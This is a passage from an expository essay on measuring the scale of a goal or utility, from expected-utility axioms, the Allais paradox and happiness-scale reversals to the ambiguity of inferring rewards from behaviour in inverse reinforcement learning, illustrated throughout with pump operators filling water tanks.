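If we know A at every depth, and know that more water is better, we can recover u up to a positive affine change by integrating twice. The curve A(z) therefore contains all the cardinal content of the goal, and a method that lets h be any increasing function leaves the curve undetermined. We need to know the direction separately because u and −u give the same A.

### Trade-offs that need a scale even without risk

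We saw from the two-day plans, with depths (6, 6) and (10, 0), that the scale can matter even when every outcome is certain. It also matters whether we apply the change of scale to each day's value or to the total.

| How to compute a plan's value | (6, 6) | (10, 0) | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the depths | 12 | 10 | (6, 6) |
| Cube each depth, then add | 432 | 1000 | (10, 0) |
| Add the depths, then cube the total | 1728 | 1000 | (6, 6) |

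In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from numerical scores, the reward is the score for a single step, and the return is the sum of rewards over a whole course of action, often with later rewards discounted. Applying an increasing function to the return preserves the ranking of all plans whose results are certain, but applying the same function to each reward may change that ranking, because it alters how much extra water on one day makes up for a shortage on another.

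Under risk, a nonlinear change in the scale of the return can also change which option ranks higher. A certain total of 12 beats an even chance of 0 or 20 if we compare expected totals (12 against 10), but loses if we cube the totals first (1728 against 4000). Adding or subtracting a constant at each step can change the ranking too, unless all plans last equally long. A two-day plan with depths of 6 and 6 beats a one-day plan with a depth of 10 by 12 to 10, but loses by 6 to 7 if we subtract 3 from each day's value.

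If the operator's value for a plan is a sum over days, choices between plans can reveal the scale without lotteries. Suppose we lower the second day's depth from 6 metres to 5 and ask how much water on the first day, starting from an empty tank, would make up for it. Then we ask the same question starting from that new first-day depth. An operator who adds up depths answers 1 metre and then 2, while one who adds up volumes answers about 4.50 metres and then 5.67. For each operator, the two steps in first-day depth are equal in value, because each makes up for the same loss on the second day. We could mark off a whole scale by continuing this way.

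Gerard Debreu's 1960 paper *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (republished as Debreu, 2013) proves that such a scale exists under certain conditions. Suppose at least three days matter, preferences are continuous over connected ranges of depths, and the operator's preferences about any group of days do not depend on the depths fixed for the other days. Then the value of a plan can be written as a sum of daily utilities, which are unique up to a common positive factor and a separate constant for each day. If only two days matter, a further condition is needed. The assumption about groups of days can fail, for instance if the operator dislikes sudden changes in depth, and then no sum of daily utilities represents the preferences.

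Debreu used the same geometry of families of parallel lines in a plane for both lotteries and independent factors such as days. The two cases have the same structure because expected utility is also a sum, over possible outcomes instead of days. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, generalised one of Debreu's theorems on additive representations and applied the result to expected utility with subjective probabilities.

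Developers of language models face the same kind of trade-off, but between prompts rather than days. Human raters usually report which of two responses to a prompt is better. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training procedure using only such comparisons can always select the best available model. In their illustration, one model fixes a dangerous medical error worth 100 units, while another makes two stylistic improvements worth 0.2 each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, and the comparisons don't show that its wins matter less. Whitfill and Slocum also tracked 100 validation prompts during one training run and found that 27% ended with a higher loss than at the start, so training was already improving results on some prompts at the expense of others.

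### People who break the axioms

The best-known evidence against the axioms comes from two questions that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Mongin gives the sums in French francs. In the first question, people choose between 100 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, they choose between an 11% chance of 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million, with nothing otherwise in either case.

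Most people who answered chose the certain 100 million in the first question and the 10% chance of 500 million in the second. No utility scale fits both choices. If we set the utility of nothing at zero, the first choice implies u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100), which simplifies to 0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500). The second choice implies 0.11u(100) < 0.10u(500). Allais thought there were good reasons for choosing this way. If so, a reasonable person may have no utility scale of the kind the theorem describes.

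Experiments reproduce the Allais paradox less consistently than its fame suggests. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, collected 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox a fragile finding. It tends to appear when the payoffs are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when experimenters show the lotteries as plain lists of probabilities. Under some conditions it reverses. Economists still disagree about how to test for it, a dispute that Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) address in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*. This fragility only partly helps defenders of expected utility, because if the wording of a lottery changes what people choose, a standard gamble may measure a different scale each time someone rewords it.

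Economists use expected utility theory to explain, predict and recommend choices, as Stefánsson notes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*. Its defenders argue differently for each use. On prediction, Friedman concedes in *In Defense of Cardinal Utility* that people violate the axioms, but argues that an imperfect tool is better than none because we can't learn from a ranking of outcomes how people choose under uncertainty. This slightly overstates the case, since dominance settles some risky choices from a ranking alone, though few of the hard ones.

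Those who defend expected utility as a recommendation appeal to consistency over time. Suppose a person has an 89% chance of receiving a fixed prize, and otherwise chooses between 100 million for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of 500 million. If the fixed prize is 100 million, this is Allais's first question, and if it is nothing, this is his second. The person chooses only if they don't receive the fixed prize, so the size of that prize seems irrelevant and their answers to the two questions should match. Mongin reports that this argument has persuaded many decision theorists.

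The argument for independence is not conclusive. Someone might decide on a plan at the outset and stick to it, without judging each later choice as if it stood alone. Or getting nothing after turning down a guaranteed fortune may be worse than getting nothing in a lottery that was likely to pay nothing. We could save independence by counting these as two different outcomes. But if we split outcomes this way whenever a choice looks inconsistent, no behaviour can break the axioms, and the theory no longer constrains the scale.

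Mongin describes rank-dependent theories, which give up independence but keep a utility for each outcome and respect dominance. They let the agent distort cumulative probabilities. Suppose the operator treats a probability q of the worse outcome as if it were √q. Indifference at p = 0.6 then means that a depth of 6 has utility 1 − √0.4, or about 0.37, rather than the 0.6 that the standard gamble would give. The operator may still have a definite scale, but we cannot find it without knowing how the operator treats probabilities.

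### Whether the numbers only summarise bets

Even if an agent satisfies every axiom, the numbers may not describe a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes two ways to understand expected utility theory. One can treat utilities as basic and derive what the agent ought to prefer, or treat preferences as basic and derive the utilities. On the second reading, a lottery's higher expected utility doesn't explain why the operator took it, because the utilities just summarize which lotteries the operator takes.

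*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* defends inferring utilities from choices by comparing it with other kinds of measurement. When we can't observe a quantity directly, we measure it through its assumed effects on things we can observe, as a thermometer relies on the expansion of mercury. The inference is not circular, because the agent could make choices that no utility function allows. Friedman adds that being fixed only up to a positive affine change doesn't count against utility, since we can do physics in Celsius or Fahrenheit without concluding that temperature is unreal.

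The temperature scale is well supported because thermometers made from different materials roughly agree and because temperature helps explain much besides the height of a mercury column. A utility scale measured with standard gambles would have similar support if it also predicted how the operator trades one day's water for another's. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't guarantee that it will. An operator could satisfy all four axioms and still value water by its depth when choosing among gambles but by its volume when trading between days. Economists in the 1950s disputed whether the theorem's utilities measure anything beyond choices among lotteries.

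## The view that strength of preference is separate from attitude to risk

An operator might turn down a gamble with a good average because each further metre of water matters less than the one before, or because every metre matters equally but the operator dislikes taking chances. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives a single utility scale that combines both influences. On the view that strength of preference is separate from attitude to risk, only how much each metre matters belongs to the goal. The goal then has a cardinal scale, but gambles alone can't reveal it.

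### Two operators whom no gamble can tell apart

Ada values water by its depth, so going from 0 to 5 metres matters to her as much as going from 5 to 10. She is cautious about risk and ranks lotteries by the expected square root of their value to her. Ben values water by the square root of its depth, so 2.5 metres is worth half as much to him as a full tank of 10 metres, because √2.5 is half of √10. He is neutral about risk and ranks lotteries by their expected value to him.

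Both therefore maximise the expected value of √z, so they agree about every lottery. Each prefers 6 metres for certain to a 55% chance of 10 (an expected √z of 2.45 against 1.74) and becomes indifferent when that chance reaches about 77.5%. A standard gamble therefore gives 6 metres a utility of 0.775 for both. That correctly measures how much Ben values 6 metres, but the figure for Ada should be 0.6.

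Let v be how much the agent values each outcome and F the agent's attitude to risk, so that choices between gambles reveal u = F(v). Any increasing v fits the same choices if F is chosen so that F(v) still equals u. For example, an operator who values volume and ranks lotteries by the expected sixth root of that value would choose exactly as Ada and Ben do. The Arrow–Pratt coefficient of u is the sum of a part due to the curvature of v and a part due to the curvature of F. At 6 metres the total is one twelfth per metre for both Ada and Ben, but it is due entirely to F for Ada and entirely to v for Ben.

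Montesano, in *The Ordinal Utility Under Uncertainty and the Measure of Risk Aversion*, proves that if an agent has both a gamble-based utility and a measure of intensity, the utility is an increasing function of the intensity, but not necessarily a linear one. In one example, an agent is indifferent between an outcome of intensity 2 and an even chance of intensities 1 and 4, whose average is 2.5. The utilities that fit this agent's choices between gambles are the logarithms of the intensities.

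Daniel Ellsberg drew the underlying distinction in 1954, in *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"*. Older economists had used "utility" to mean a quantity that people could compare by introspection, without gambles, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern defined it through choices among gambles. Ellsberg argued that these were different concepts, measured differently, and that they need not give the same numbers.

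### Comparing differences without gambling

If Ada and Ben differ, the evidence has to come from something other than their gambles. In the 1930s, Oskar Lange took up the comparisons between changes that Pareto had set aside. R. G. D. Allen, Hicks's co-author, objected that no act of choice expresses such a comparison, so only introspection could support it.

The philosopher Patrick Suppes thought choices could reveal strength of preference. In a 1955 paper with Muriel Winet, he imagined a housewife who owns a toaster and a floor waxer and may trade the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Her choice shows which improvement she values more. The same test works for the tanks. Suppose Ada and Ben each look after two tanks, one empty and one at 5 metres, and each can raise one of them by 5 metres. Ada is indifferent, while Ben chooses the empty tank, because that step is worth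 2.24 to him and the other 0.93.

Baccelli and Mongin examine three kinds of choice that Suppes hoped would measure such differences, and conclude that only exchanges of this sort succeed. Choices among gambles fail for a reason that R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave in 1957. An expected-utility maximiser who prefers an even chance of w or z to an even chance of y or x must have u(w) − u(x) greater than u(y) − u(z). But none of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concerns strength of preference, so this inequality doesn't show that the differences measure it. How often people choose one option over another also fails as a measure, partly because many people who choose inconsistently may have no stable ranking of options, let alone of differences.

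The exchange method assumes that the value of one tank doesn't depend on the level in the other. It also requires an experimenter to force a choice when both exchanges would make things worse. Baccelli and Mongin think this is no more artificial than asking people about lotteries in a laboratory. Suppes never ran the experiment.

Even a complete ordering of preference differences can be represented by more than one numerical scale. If v represents the ordering by subtraction, eᵛ represents it equally well by division, because a larger difference in v is a larger ratio of eᵛ. As with expected utility, the scale is unique up to its zero and unit only once we choose a convention, here that differences in the numbers stand for differences in preference.

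### When gambles do give the right scale

Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *‘Utilite cardinale’ dans le certain et choix dans le risque*, compare a scale of strength of preference with a utility scale based on choices between lotteries. Suppose both scales exist and every lottery is exactly as good as some certain outcome. Then the scales agree, apart from zero and unit, if and only if the step from x to y is as large as the step from y to z whenever y is as good as an even chance of x or z.

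Ben meets this condition. He values an even chance of an empty or a full tank the same as a certain 2.5 metres, which is also his halfway point. Ada values the gamble the same way, but her halfway point is 5 metres, so she does not meet it. The proof works by repeated halving. If the scales agree at the midpoint of every interval, they agree at the quarters, then the eighths, and so on, and the ordering of outcomes determines the rest. This argument fails when there are only a few separate outcomes. For example, if the only possible depths were 0, 6 and 10 metres, neither operator would regard an even gamble between two of them as exactly as good as the third, so there would be no case in which to test the condition.

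Maurice Allais insisted that the scale of psychological value and the scale of gamble-based utility had to coincide, and he used this to argue against expected utility theory. He told a conference in Paris in 1952 that a sound theory of risk must take account of both the average of psychological values and their spread around it. If gamble-based utilities measured those values, expected utility would leave out the spread. Some defenders of the theory denied that values existed apart from gambles. Others answered that the utilities already include the agent's reaction to the spread, as Ada's do. Bouyssou and Vansnick accept the second answer on mathematical grounds, and reject one of Allais's proofs that the scales must agree.

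They also prove a weaker result. Suppose that adding the same amount of value to every outcome of a lottery always adds that amount to the value of its certain equivalent. Then F is either a straight line or an exponential curve, and a single number describes the agent's caution. Ada doesn't satisfy this condition, since her F is a square root.

Most experiments that Bouyssou and Vansnick review found large differences between the same person's two scales, and participants who were asked about the difference often mentioned features specific to risk. This seems to support separating strength of preference from attitude to risk. But one of these experiments, by Mark McCord and Richard de Neufville in 1983, found differences about as large between two gamble-based scales obtained with different questions. Bouyssou and Vansnick therefore suspect that such interviews partly construct a person's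 preferences. Some people also doubt that questions about strength of preference mean anything. When the economist Mark Machina was asked whether he would prefer an inheritance of 400 million to one of 200 million more intensely than 300 million to 100 million, he said that he would ask what the question meant.

### Harsanyi, Sen and the scale of well-being

The dispute matters most in ethics, where people want to add up how well different lives go. John Harsanyi assumed that the expected utility axioms hold both for the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for each person and for the ranking by how good they are overall. He also assumed that if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and that if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. It follows that overall goodness is a sum of individual von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities,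 with suitable units. Harsanyi took this as a proof of utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being.

Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's sum of utilities need not be a sum of well-being. Suppose an authority can leave the tanks of two villages at 5 metres each, or leave one at 10 and the other empty, and each village's gamble-based utility is √z, where z is its water level in metres. Harsanyi's sum favours the equal levels by 4.47 to 3.16. If well-being is also √z, an authority that follows this sum maximises total well-being. If well-being is z, the total is 10 either way, and the authority is giving extra weight to the worse-off village, which utilitarianism doesn't allow.

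John Weymark developed the objection formally. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), he later granted that a reply by John Broome and Mathias Risse draws attention to a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he didn't think the reply rescued Harsanyi. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) remark that economists who already disliked utilitarianism tended to accept Sen's criticism without examining it further.

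Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi and calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". Her argument depends on what "well-being" meant before decision theory. She compares this to asking whether a cubic package that is "twice as big" as another needs a doorway twice as wide. The ordinary meaning of "big" determines which package is bigger, but not whether "twice as big" refers to side length, face area or volume. Similarly, she tentatively suggests, what earlier utilitarians meant by "well-being" determined which lives were better for the people living them, but not how much better. Harsanyi could then give the word a more precise meaning and prove something about it without changing the subject.

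Her argument leaves room for other scales. One could count the just distinguishable steps of happiness between two states, or adopt the natural units of whatever in the brain underlies happiness, such as a firing rate. Both suggestions assume that well-being is happiness, and the evidence for either is thin. One could also use trade-offs between parts of a life, such as health and education, provided each part contributes independently of the others. Greaves doubts that they do. (She also accepts a separate criticism, that Harsanyi didn't show how to compare one person's units with another's.)

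This defence is strongest for someone who wants a single number for use in ethics and has no other way to define it. It helps less with Ada and Ben, who would fill different tanks when offered the exchange. If such facts exist, they are evidence about how much each operator values water, and a definition based on gambles would leave them out. But Sen needs to identify some of these facts, not just say that well-being might have had another scale.

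### A separate function for risk

Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) tries to separate utility from attitude to risk within choices among gambles. In her theory, an agent has a utility function u and a risk function r, which gives each probability a weight between 0 and 1. With outcomes numbered from worst to best, a lottery is worth

u(x₁) + r(p₂) × (u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + … + r(pₙ) × (u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)),

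where pᵢ is the chance of getting xᵢ or something better. The agent starts from the worst outcome, which is guaranteed, and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r of its chance. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements that are merely possible count for less than their probability, and the agent is cautious.

Buchak's formula has the same form as those of the rank-dependent theories, but she interprets it differently. She takes the function r to describe how an agent with accurate beliefs weighs the chance of doing well against the risk of doing badly, rather than a mistake about probabilities. She thinks rational agents may settle this weighting for themselves. Her theory allows the usual answers to Allais's questions. With r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, 100 million and 500 million, the certain 100 million has a value of 1, compared with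 0.9901 for the mixed gamble, and the 10% chance of 500 million has a value of 0.02, compared with 0.0121 for the 11% chance of 100 million.

A third operator, Cora, values water by its depth and has r(p) = p². When she chooses between a certain depth and a gamble on a full or an empty tank, she always agrees with Ada and Ben. If the certain depth is 6 metres, for example, all three switch at 77.5%. But an even chance of 5 or 7 metres is worth 5.5 metres to her and 5.96 to them. We can therefore use gambles to distinguish Cora from the other two, and also to recover her scale.

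Suppose the better outcome of an even gamble between 10 metres and an empty tank is reduced to 9 metres, and we ask how much the worse outcome must improve to compensate. Cora answers a third of a metre. If we repeat the question with the worse outcome starting at that level, she again answers a third. The weight r(0.5) affects both answers equally, so the equal steps show that she values each metre equally. Ada and Ben each answer about 0.026 metres the first time and 0.079 metres the second.

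So Buchak's method works if caution takes the form she describes. Ada's caution doesn't, because she is cautious about the amount of value she gets, not about chances. The method would therefore assign her the utility √z and no caution, the same as Ben. Cora breaks the independence axiom, so she has the same difficulties sticking to plans as other agents who break it.

### Average happiness depends on the scale

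Researchers can avoid gambles by using surveys that ask people how happy they are. The US General Social Survey offers three answers: very happy, pretty happy and not too happy. These answers rank people but don't show whether the categories are equally spaced. Researchers who compare the average happiness of two groups therefore face the pump operator's problem, except that they average over people instead of lottery outcomes.

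In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) show when answers on a three-point scale establish that group A is happier on average than group B, whatever increasing scale is used. Nobody in A may give the lowest answer, nobody in B may give the highest, and the share of A giving the highest must be at least as large as the share of B giving the middle one. Otherwise, the unknown spread of happiness within each category could reverse the comparison. No two groups they examined met these conditions. In one international survey, none of the 1,300 Malaysian respondents chose the lowest answer, but every other country had people in all three categories, so Malaysia couldn't be ranked above or below any of them.

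Researchers usually go further by assuming that happiness h follows a bell curve in each group on some common scale. Suppose A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while B has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 1.2. On this scale A is happier. Now replace h by e^(ch), an increasing function that stretches the top of the scale. A group with mean μ and standard deviation σ then has the average

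exp(cμ + ½c²σ²).

B overtakes A when c exceeds 2 × 0.1/(1.44 − 1), or about 0.45, because the stretch favours B's larger spread. If A had the larger spread, stretching the bottom of the scale with −e^(−ch) would reverse the order. Stretches of this kind can reverse the order unless the two spreads are exactly equal.

In their 2018 empirical appendix, Bond and Lang apply this to nine well-known findings. If happiness follows a bell curve, Nigeria is the fifth-happiest of 59 countries. Stretching the top until happiness is about as unevenly distributed as wealth in the United States puts Nigeria first, and an equally strong stretch of the bottom puts it last. In Europe, if life satisfaction follows a bell curve, a percentage point of unemployment reduces it as much as 1.73 points of inflation. A mild stretch of the top (c = 0.375) lowers that figure to 1, and an equal stretch of the bottom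 raises it to 2.06. A natural interpretation is that stretching the bottom gives more weight to the least happy people, who may include many of the unemployed.

Kaiser and Vendrik (2021) argue in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research?* that the reversals are less threatening than they look. They present evidence that people use happiness scales roughly linearly. They also show that a reversal is possible only if the variable under study has different effects at different levels of happiness. If marriage raised happiness at every level, married people would rank higher on every increasing scale, for the same reason that a dominant lottery does. In German survey data, Kaiser and Vendrik found reversals impossible or implausible for a wide range of demographic variables.

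Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested the problem on a much larger scale. They found that some increasing transformation could reverse the sign of about 60% of their estimates. The figure fell to 25% when they allowed only plausible departures from equal spacing, which they defined as those below 0.20 on their index of non-linearity. A working-paper version covers over 40,000 estimates from more than 80 papers and includes new experiments in which people's use of scales was only mildly non-linear. It concludes that signs and statistical significance are largely robust, but relative magnitudes are not.

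Bond and Lang's unemployment figures illustrate that conclusion. Unemployment and inflation both reduce life satisfaction under all three of the scales above, but a government deciding how much inflation to accept for lower unemployment needs the ratio between their effects, which ranges from 1 to about 2 depending on the scale. Kaiser's evidence therefore makes many qualitative findings safer, but it doesn't give happiness a precise scale, and groups may still use the answers differently. Bond and Lang rejected the assumption of a common reporting standard in every case where they could test it, though those tests assumed a bell curve or a stretched version of one.

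### What response times can add

People tend to decide more slowly when two options are close in value. If response time depends only on the gap in value and falls as the gap grows, it can be used to rank differences in preference, much as Suppes's exchanges can. Ada would take as long to choose 5 metres over an empty tank as to choose 10 metres over 5. Ben would make the first choice faster than the second. With enough depths to compare, these rankings could determine an operator's scale, except for its zero and unit, without any gambles.

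People's choices vary from one occasion to the next, which makes even the ranking uncertain. In *Time Will Tell* (2021), Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer model this by letting the difference in value between x and y fluctuate around its true average. Suppose someone chooses x on 60% of occasions, when the difference is 1 in favour of x, and y on the other 40%, when the difference is 2 in favour of y. The average difference is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so the person prefers y despite choosing x more often. One can't infer this from choice frequencies alone without assuming a particular shape for the distribution of the fluctuations.

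Response times help because a larger momentary difference produces a faster choice. Suppose that, for every time limit t, the person chooses x within t at least as often as they choose y within t. Then for every size s, differences of at least s in favour of x are at least as common as differences of at least s in favour of y. Writing d for the momentary difference in favour of x, its average is

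∫ [P(d ≥ s) − P(d ≤ −s)] ds, taken over all s from 0 upwards.

The expression in brackets is never negative, so the average is not negative either, and x is therefore at least as good as y. This holds for any distribution of the fluctuations and any relation between difference and speed, as long as larger differences go with greater speed and the relation is the same in both directions.

In the 60–40 example, the fast choices are all of y but x is chosen more often overall, so the test is inconclusive. This is correct, because the times don't show whether the faster choices come from a difference of 2 or of 1.2, and with 1.2 the average would favour x. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer reach stronger conclusions by assuming more about the fluctuations. If the fluctuations have the same shape for every pair of options, response times can also help predict a person's choices from pairs they haven't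 yet faced. The researchers tested their methods on existing data from choices between snack foods and reported high predictive accuracy.

Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer applied the idea to surveys in *Happy Times* (2023). They assume that people respond faster the further they are from the dividing line between two answers, and they found evidence for this in an online survey experiment. Suppose that at every moment more of group A than of group B have answered "happy", and fewer have answered "unhappy". If both groups share the same dividing line and the same relation between distance and speed, then A's happiness dominates B's, so A is happier on average on every increasing scale. Researchers can thus use response times to make some of the comparisons that Bond and Lang showed can't be made from the answers alone. Liu and Netzer also used response times to test the usual assumptions about how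 happiness is distributed. The data contradicted those assumptions in some cases, but on the whole supported the qualitative conclusions that researchers had drawn from them.

All these methods need response times to reflect value and little else. An operator may pick 5 metres over an empty tank quickly just because the two are easy to tell apart. A case that Leonard Savage put to Luce causes similar trouble for response times. Baccelli and Mongin discuss it as an objection to measuring preference by choice frequencies. In it, a boy hesitates between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, and also between the pony and a better bicycle, but he takes the better bicycle over the ordinary one at once. If hesitation always meant a small difference in value, the two bicycles would have to be close together and far apart in value. The times would still be consistent with a ranking of the three presents,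 but they couldn't all measure the differences in value between them.

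## The view that a variable's meaning lies in the mechanism that uses it

Suppose a method returns −216 for a tank. We can't tell whether the operator wants to raise or lower that number without knowing what the operator does with it. On the view that a variable's meaning lies in the mechanism that uses it, a goal variable has no direction or scale of its own and gets both from that mechanism. Changing the variable's scale then only relabels its values if the mechanism is changed to match, and otherwise changes the goal.

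### Changing the variable and its reader together

Suppose the operator maximises the expected value of u(z), and we recover w = h(z) instead of z, for some invertible h. Since z = h⁻¹(w),

E[u(z)] = E[u(h⁻¹(w))].

We can therefore describe the operator as reading w, applying h⁻¹ and then u, and maximising the expected result. Every lottery keeps its value, so every choice stays the same, even if h is decreasing. The function that produces the operator's choices can undo the change of scale, and von Kügelgen and colleagues note the same of the function that produces the photographs.

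Suppose an operator maximises expected depth, and we recover w = −z³, where z is the depth in metres. Depths of 0, 6 and 10 metres then appear as 0, −216 and −1000. Since z = −∛w, the operator maximises the expected value of −∛w, and so still prefers the certain 6 metres to the 55% chance of 10.

Now an engineer copies w out of the operator and feeds it to a program that maximises the expected value of any number it receives. Offered the same choice, the program also takes the certain 6. But given a choice between a full tank and an empty one, it drains the tank, because 0 is greater than −1000. If the engineer notices this and reverses the sign, the program fills tanks but takes the lottery, because it now maximises expected volume.

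| What the program maximises on average | Full tank or empty tank | Certain 6 or lottery |
|---|---|---|
| −∛w (reader rewritten to match) | Full | Certain 6 |
| w (copied as it is) | Empty | Certain 6 |
| −w (sign corrected only) | Full | Lottery |

The same thing happens with mechanisms that don't maximise anything. A simple controller might run the pump whenever z is below 6. The equivalent rule for w is to run the pump whenever w is above −216. If the engineer feeds w to a controller that still checks for values below 6, the pump never stops, because w is never above 0. The copied variable therefore empties tanks when a maximiser uses it and overfills them when this controller does. To move the goal to another machine, the engineer has to copy the mechanism that reads w along with w itself, or work out h⁻¹.

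### When the mechanism is unknown too

The derivation assumes the reader is known, but people who infer goals from behaviour usually have to infer the reader as well. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied this problem for inverse reinforcement learning, the task of recovering an agent's reward function from its behaviour.

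This model of a person has two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives each action in each state a number from −1 to 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, which is a rule that picks an action in every state. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the person's policy π perfectly can rule out every pair (p, R) except those for which p(R) = π.

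This rules out no reward function at all. For any R, there is a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. Such a planner is artificial, but less artificial ones cause trouble too. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p does with its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

An operator who wants full tanks and is good at filling them has the same policy as one who wants empty tanks but is so bad at emptying them that he fills them. Here −R takes the place of w, and −p is the mechanism that reads it, changed to match.

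Armstrong and Mindermann's simplest example builds a reward function from the policy itself. Suppose the operator pumps when the tank is low and stops when it is high. Let R_π give 1 to whatever action the policy prescribes and 0 to every other action. A greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, then follows the policy exactly. An anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, also follows it exactly if the reward function is −R_π. The same behavior can therefore be interpreted as free of mistakes if the planner is greedy, or as consisting entirely of mistakes if it is anti-greedy.

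Watching the operator for longer can't show which of these accounts is right, because they agree about every tank, including tanks nobody has tried. Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. For instance, multiplying all rewards by a positive number changes no optimal choice, and some ambiguities disappear if one watches an optimal agent in enough different environments.

Ada and Ben, who agree about every gamble, are a mild example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. If attitude to risk counts as part of the planner, Ada has a reward of z and a cautious planner, and Ben has a reward of √z and a risk-neutral one.

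This matters to an assistant that has to act on the operator's behalf, though not to someone who only wants to predict what the operator will do. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a limit on any assistant that learns only from past records. Suppose two possible worlds produce the same records, but the person would want action a₀ in one and a₁ in the other. Whatever procedure the assistant uses, its chances of picking a₀ and a₁ add up to at most 1, so in at least one of the worlds it is wrong at least half the time, however long the records are.

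### Why simplicity does not separate a goal from its reverse

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that produces them (their Kolmogorov complexity). Reversing both parts adds only a few symbols to the program in any reasonable programming language, so a pair and its reverse always have similar complexity.

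Choosing whichever description is shorter by those few symbols doesn't work when both have the same code. For example, a program that stores −z for each option and picks the option with the smallest value could describe an operator who wants water and treats −z as a cost. It could also describe one who wants an empty tank, treats −z as a reward, and always picks the worst option.

Armstrong and Mindermann also show that the greedy, anti-greedy and input-ignoring accounts are all close to the simplest possible, because any account of the operator yields the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into one of these three. They conjecture that any account people would find reasonable is noticeably more complex, because it would have to include human biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay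 for goods. A full account would have to include the size of that effect for wine and for chocolate.

This conjecture is less secure than the rest of the argument. An account can be complex and still be the shortest way to produce complex behaviour. A similar argument would also count against the use of simplicity in physics, since a "law" that merely lists every event fits the data perfectly. Yet physicists rely on simplicity with great success. Simplicity may favour a reasonable account over the artificial ones, but the reverse of that account would be just as simple.

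### What an assumption about rationality would have to establish

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring a goal from behaviour requires *normative assumptions*. These are beliefs that don't come from the observations, about what counts as roughly rational or which rewards are likely. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they judge what others want all the time and often agree.

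Recent work accepts the result. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, cite it for the claim that behaviour alone doesn't reveal human preferences. Other researchers have worked out how much particular assumptions achieve. A common one is that an agent is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that it chooses each action a with a probability proportional to

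exp(βR(a)),

where β measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. Only the product βR affects the choices, so β and R produce exactly the same behaviour as −β and −R. Researchers exclude the reversed pair by assuming that β is not negative. No amount of choice data can test that assumption, although the data might show that the formula as a whole fits badly.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) compares this assumption with a weaker one for agents that are still learning what they like, such as someone trying different genres of film. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational and its estimates approach the true rewards, an observer who knows β can recover the rewards from how often the agent takes each action, once a convention fixes their sum. If the observer assumes only that the agent's average shortfall from the best action approaches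 zero, the observer can learn which action is best but is not guaranteed to get the other values right. For example, if an operator settles on full tanks, the observer can learn that 10 metres is best, but not whether 6 is nearly as good or barely better than 0.

Behaviour also depends on beliefs. An operator who opens the drain may want an empty tank, or may want a full one and think that the valve lets water in. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, without further restrictions, we can't infer an agent's rewards, its beliefs about what its actions lead to, and its discounting of the future all at once from its behaviour. If we can treat the rewards as known, we can sometimes recover the beliefs, but this takes the goal as given. The paper's example is a player serving in a game, who gets 1 for winning and 0 otherwise.

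The modest assumption that operators mostly succeed at what they are trying to do is enough to fix the direction. Fixing the scale takes a more detailed theory of rationality, and people disagree about such theories. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about which choices in Allais's two questions were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Someone who thinks Allais's typical respondent made a mistake will attribute the pull of certainty to the planner, while someone who thinks the respondent chose well will attribute it to the goal.

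### What evidence from inside the system would have to establish

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees only behaviour. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), traces two versions of the observer's problem to the 1970s. Donald Davidson asked how to work out a person's beliefs and desires from behaviour alone, while David Lewis asked how to work them out from all the physical facts about the person. Nobody knows all those facts about a human brain, but researchers can know nearly everything about the computations in a neural network.

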